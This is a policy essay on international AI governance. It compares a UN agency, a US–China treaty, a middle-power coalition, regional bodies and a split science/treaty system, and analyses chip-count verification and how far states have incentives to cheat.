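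The seismologists tested their methods before there was a treaty. Singapore or Malaysia could likewise invite American and Chinese engineers to count a random sample of 300 chips at a volunteer's data centre. A few false entries could be planted in the register beforehand to test whether the engineers find them. Nobody's compliance would be in question, so the host would not have to accuse anyone, and the American and Chinese governments would learn whether they could trust the count.

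## Five designs compared

Engineers could run a trial count of chips without setting up a new body, but the founders of a permanent body would have to settle its entry terms, seats, benefits and inspectors together. Five designs have a named proposal or a working precedent: a universal UN body, an agreement led by the United States and China, a coalition started by middle powers, regional bodies that recognise one another's checks, and a split system that keeps science separate from verification.

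### A universal UN body

Supporters of a UN body argue that countries exposed to the risks of AI have a fair claim to help write the rules. A pathogen designed with an AI model, for example, would spread to countries that had no part in building the model. Nearly all of these countries are already UN members. In June 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. The advisory body he then appointed was more cautious. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a dialogue, both of which now exist, and left an agency with verification powers for later, in case the risks became more acute.

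A complete version would add a testing laboratory and an inspectorate. Every member would sit in an assembly, and a smaller board would run the body. As at the IAEA, some board seats would go to the most technically advanced states, and regional elections would fill the rest. Members would pay on the UN's usual scale, under which richer countries pay more.

The difficulty is that the General Assembly cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. The Security Council can, but the United States and China can each veto this. Inspection would therefore need a treaty that both had ratified, and President Trump opposes one. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen in November that regulation could hamper innovation.

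### An agreement led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for a great-power agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and proposes preventing anyone from building it until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades. It includes a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

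The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Members would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because it could let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations.

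An Executive Council would govern all this, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, so either could block any decision. The two would appoint the head of a technical body, set the budget and approve surprise inspections, and they could veto the technical body's decisions. They could also amend the treaty without the other members. Other members could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that defines forbidden research. The Council could add members. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI might join, but leave that to negotiation.

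The case for concentrating power in two governments is serious. AI changes quickly, and two governments can revise a threshold faster than a hundred can. The treaty also can't work without the consent of these two in particular, and each would want to check on the other using its own intelligence services. Other states would benefit from joining because members could buy AI chips under a presumption of approval, while outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget.

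Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members and no vetoes. A hedging state would accept much more by joining than it does as an IAEA member. In the earlier example, a Malaysian company rents 3,000 H100 chips in Johor to a Chinese developer. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips would pass 10^22 operations in under two and a half hours and 10^24 in about ten days. So almost any serious training there would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and either could refuse. The American inspector could reject a Chinese tenant for commercial reasons while citing safety.

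The technical body would also have to give Washington and Beijing everything it learned, without filtering, although a host state would need limits on inspection data. Hedging governments value being able to leave, and leaving would be very expensive. A member would have to give a year's notice and then hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. On Batam, that could mean every processor at the planned campus.

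The hardest clause would let a member, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes against any state, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that the state was building superintelligence. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

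Most hedging states could accept the cap on training, since they have no developers close to reaching it. They would probably refuse the rest of the design unless the two powers changed it. Inspectors employed by the technical body could approve training runs in third countries, and the two powers could receive only a pass or a fail for those sites. Host states could vote on the Council when it discussed inspections on their territory. With these changes, each power would still keep its veto over the limits on its own developers.

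Scher and colleagues also mention an option that would give host states much more influence. The two powers could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. Malaysia, for example, would then hold infrastructure from each side as security, but it would also have promised to seize American or Chinese property in a crisis. I doubt that many hedging governments would want that job.

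### How far Washington and Beijing have got

The two governments are discussing AI, but nothing close to that draft. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so each side has a reason to attend even if it expects no agreement. Negotiators discussed AI again during trade consultations in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

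During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. However, the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House told CBS News that both leaders had agreed on the term (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

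Both announcements scheduled the next exchange for November. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but no agreement on military decisions. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons.

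None of these commitments limits what either country may train, so inspectors have nothing to check yet. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but they will probably spend most of their time on tariffs.

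The talks are mildly good news for hedging states, because rivals who warn each other about accidents are less dangerous to the countries around them. But the incident channel is bilateral, so a third country where an accident happened would have no place in it. Trump and Xi also discussed trade and Taiwan in Shenzhen, and governments in the region could reasonably worry that a future limit on AI would be part of a larger bargain made without them.

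### A coalition that middle powers start

Advocates of a middle-power coalition don't want to wait for that bargain. In June 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a "third path with impact". ANI's *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026) reports him as saying that Canada and the European Union together have a larger population and stronger defences than the United States or China, and a comparable economy. The population claim is true for the United States but not for China, which has nearly three times as many people as Canada and the EU combined. The defence claim is doubtful for both countries.

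Several proposals followed in the autumn. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) proposes that Britain help organise cooperation. Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) argues for putting AI governance at the centre of that charter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, describes a looser approach with separate coalitions for separate issues.

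The Brookings proposal of September 2026 gives the fullest account of what such a coalition could bargain with. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers, specialised materials and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They also have large public sectors that buy technology, and factories whose operating data would be valuable for training robots. Brookings recommends that they commit to buying from one another, which would give their companies dependable customers. It opposes threats to cut off supplies, because these would provoke the confrontation they are trying to avoid.

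This plan is for industry, but a safety body could also use its members' purchasing power. Members might agree that their hospitals, power grids and railways would buy only AI models that had passed the coalition's tests. An American or Chinese developer would then have to submit its model for testing or lose the sale, and neither government would have to sign anything. *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) objects that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI. If so, dealing with those firms as a customer is a sensible way for a coalition to start.

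Brookings expects that Washington might oppose the coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, using its military alliances to discourage members or imposing tariffs on semiconductors. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings treats as a model for the coalition, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A coalition could stockpile chips and make its software easy to move between suppliers, which would help it withstand restrictions for a while, but it would still depend on American technology.

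### Regional bodies that accept one another's checks

Nobody has published a full plan for linked regional bodies, but parts of such a system exist. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear sites through ABACC, and ASEAN has agreed to set up its own AI Safety Network. Supporters can argue that neighbours know the local companies, speak the languages and have to live with the results of a bad inspection. A government that would refuse an American team might accept one from a neighbouring country.

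The new element is recognition, which means that one region accepts another's inspection instead of repeating it. The European Union and the United States do this for medicine factories. Each assessed whether the other's inspectors were good enough, and now relies on their reports. They agreed on the idea in 1998 but did not fully apply it to medicines for people until 2019, even though they were allies with similar laws.

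A developer who wants to cheat may choose the region with the weakest detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four regional bodies would catch a forbidden training run 95, 95, 90 and 40 percent of the time. The average is 80 percent, but a developer who knows these figures will rent chips in the fourth region, so the system's chance of catching the run is 40 percent.

A few spot checks would not help much. If inspectors from one of the best regions independently rechecked a tenth of the sites in the weakest region, the chance of catching the developer would rise only to about 46 percent. Raising it to 80 percent would require rechecking about 70 percent of the sites, and recognition would then save little work. Training the weakest region's inspectors properly would be cheaper.

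Regional bodies also suit host states better than they suit the leading AI states. Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia could inspect one another, but it is hard to imagine the United States letting Canada and Mexico inspect its data centres through a North American body, or China accepting a similar arrangement.

### Open science and a separate verification treaty

A split system would have two charters. Any state could join the first body, which would assess research, write voluntary standards and run joint tests. The second charter would be a treaty that sets limits on AI and provides for inspection, and states would decide separately whether to join it. Scher and colleagues expect something similar in practice, with different agreements probably covering different parts of their draft.

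Nuclear governance already works this way. India has belonged to the IAEA since 1957 and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a single charter had covered both the agency and the treaty, India would have had to accept a bargain it considered unjust or stay out of the agency. Supporters can also cite the nuclear test ban treaty, whose monitoring stations send data to governments every day even though it is not in force.

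The second charter should also avoid the test ban treaty's ratification rule. That treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up. An AI treaty would need the United States and China, but beyond those two it could require, say, any six of fifteen listed host states, so that none of the fifteen could delay it alone.

### The same questions for each

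The table assumes that each design works roughly as its supporters intend. For the great-power agreement it follows the draft treaty.

| | Universal UN body | US–China agreement | Middle-power coalition | Linked regional bodies | Split system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What joining signals | Almost nothing | Little about which side a state favours | Distance from Washington, or closeness to its allies | Little, since neighbours join too | Almost nothing for science; for the treaty, little while both powers belong |
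| Who has seats | All in the assembly, some on the board | The United States and China | The founders | Neighbours, in each region | All in the science body; treaty members on the treaty's board |
| What members gain | Training, shared tests, a vote | Permission to buy and run AI chips | Joint purchasing and testing | Fewer repeated inspections | Research and tests at once; more for treaty members |
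| Membership of rival bodies | Allowed | Not addressed in the rules on the Council or withdrawal, but chip sales to non-members are restricted | Allowed, unless Washington objects | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who inspects | International staff | American and Chinese inspectors, with the technical body | Coalition staff, in members' territory | Neighbours, with outside checks | International staff under the treaty |
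| If one great power leaves | Science continues, inspection there stops | The agreement probably collapses | Little changes | Regional checks continue elsewhere | Science continues, the treaty may collapse |

The US–China agreement does surprisingly well on the first question. Signing it favours neither sponsor, so a hedging government could find its decision easy to explain to Washington and Beijing. But joining would give the state almost no say, and staying out would make it look as if it wanted to build superintelligence. The government could therefore find it very hard to explain to its own parliament why it signed.

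The middle-power coalition probably wouldn't suit hedgers well. The proposals centre on Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and the proposed charter is for democracies. Indonesia would be joining a group made up mostly of American allies at a time when they were quarrelling with Washington. As Brookings points out, the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative" initiatives could also cover a project with no Chinese members. Lametti's single-issue coalitions would suit hedgers better, since a state could join one on model testing without endorsing anything else.

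Designs that would survive a great power's departure tend to be those that require little of it. A coalition of customers does not include China, so it would not depend on China staying. The US–China agreement would control the most dangerous training while it lasted, but either power could end it. In the split system, only the treaty would be at risk, though hedging middle powers might feel they had to leave it if China did.

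A less visible weakness of the split system is that it separates benefits from duties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered nuclear technology in return for inspection. If the open science body gives every state training and test results, a host state has less reason to sign the treaty that lets inspectors in. The system would have to reserve some benefits for treaty members, such as help securing data centres or easier approval for buying chips. Easier approval is the most attractive of these, but only the governments that control the chip supply can offer it.

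### Four objections to admitting hedging states

Leaving hedging states out could avoid much of this trouble. The United States and China have most of the computing power, and the main Cold War treaties on nuclear arsenals had two parties. On this view, adding a hundred other signatories would slow the agreement and add little of substance.

The best reply to the objection comes from Scher and colleagues, who want the two powers in charge. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in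 a little over four years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. The 3,000 chips in Johor could then train it in ten days. The objection is right about the first year or two and is a good reason to begin with the two leaders, but it gets weaker every year after that.

A second worry is that wide membership weakens rules. The UN's dialogue on AI and ASEAN's talks on the South China Sea seem to support this, but their weakness may come more from the search for wording that everyone will accept than from the number of members. The commission that supervised the Korean armistice failed completely even though it had only four members.

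The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample. It has 193 parties, requires them to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and lets inspectors into private chemical plants. About forty states, some of them non-aligned, negotiated the text in Geneva, and the rest then decided whether to accept it. A small group can write strict rules for a large membership if states can't reopen the text when they join. Any party may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Verification has instead depended on routine inspections, which is a reason for an AI treaty to rely on them too.

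A government could also free ride by joining for the chips and training while quietly ignoring its other commitments. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry with the members' help, and then withdraw. They propose sharing chips generously, because chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, but being strict with the machines that make them. The same principle would work for other benefits. A body could be generous with those it can cut off if a state cheats, such as test results, and strict with those it can't take back, such as factories.

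A rough calculation suggests that cheating would cost a host state more than it would gain. Suppose the state lets an operator hide 1,700 chips on Batam, 1 percent of the site, and each chip earns $2 an hour, for a total of about $30 million a year. Membership is worth $20 million a year to the state, and a state caught cheating loses it for five years, which costs $100 million. The random check of 300 chips finds a gap of that size 95 percent of the time, so the expected loss is $95 million. Hiding a tenth as many chips earns $3 million a year, and the check catches it only 26 percent of the time, but the expected loss of $26 million is still far larger than the gain.

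These figures assume that the body always punishes a state it catches. If the members agreed to do so only one time in four, the expected loss from hiding 1,700 chips would fall to about $24 million, less than the $30 million gain, and cheating would be profitable even though inspection worked as well as before. So the charter should suspend benefits automatically after an unexplained gap, and require a vote to restore them.

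The last objection is the hardest to answer because no charter clause can stop Washington or Beijing from threatening to withhold chips, loans or market access from a state that joins. Brookings accepts this and advises middle powers to prepare for pressure, since backing away from every independent project would leave them following Washington's priorities.

A body can still make the demand harder to justify. A great power can hardly punish others for joining a body it belongs to, and even if it stays outside, a large membership is harder to punish. The American position has also become more awkward since September. Milev (2026), in *Waico and China's AI diplomacy*, interprets the new US–China dialogue as a pragmatic effort to put guardrails on the technology race. If the United States can set up a channel with China for AI accidents, it can't easily tell Malaysia that discussing them with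 China is disloyal. Supplying chips to Chinese companies is different, so Washington has less reason to object to a safety body that stays out of that trade.

This reply works best for states that have something the great power needs, such as Kazakhstan, which has minerals. A small country that buys all its chips from one supplier and has nothing the supplier wants would probably have to obey. The body could admit it as an observer, so its engineers could attend technical meetings until its government was free to join.
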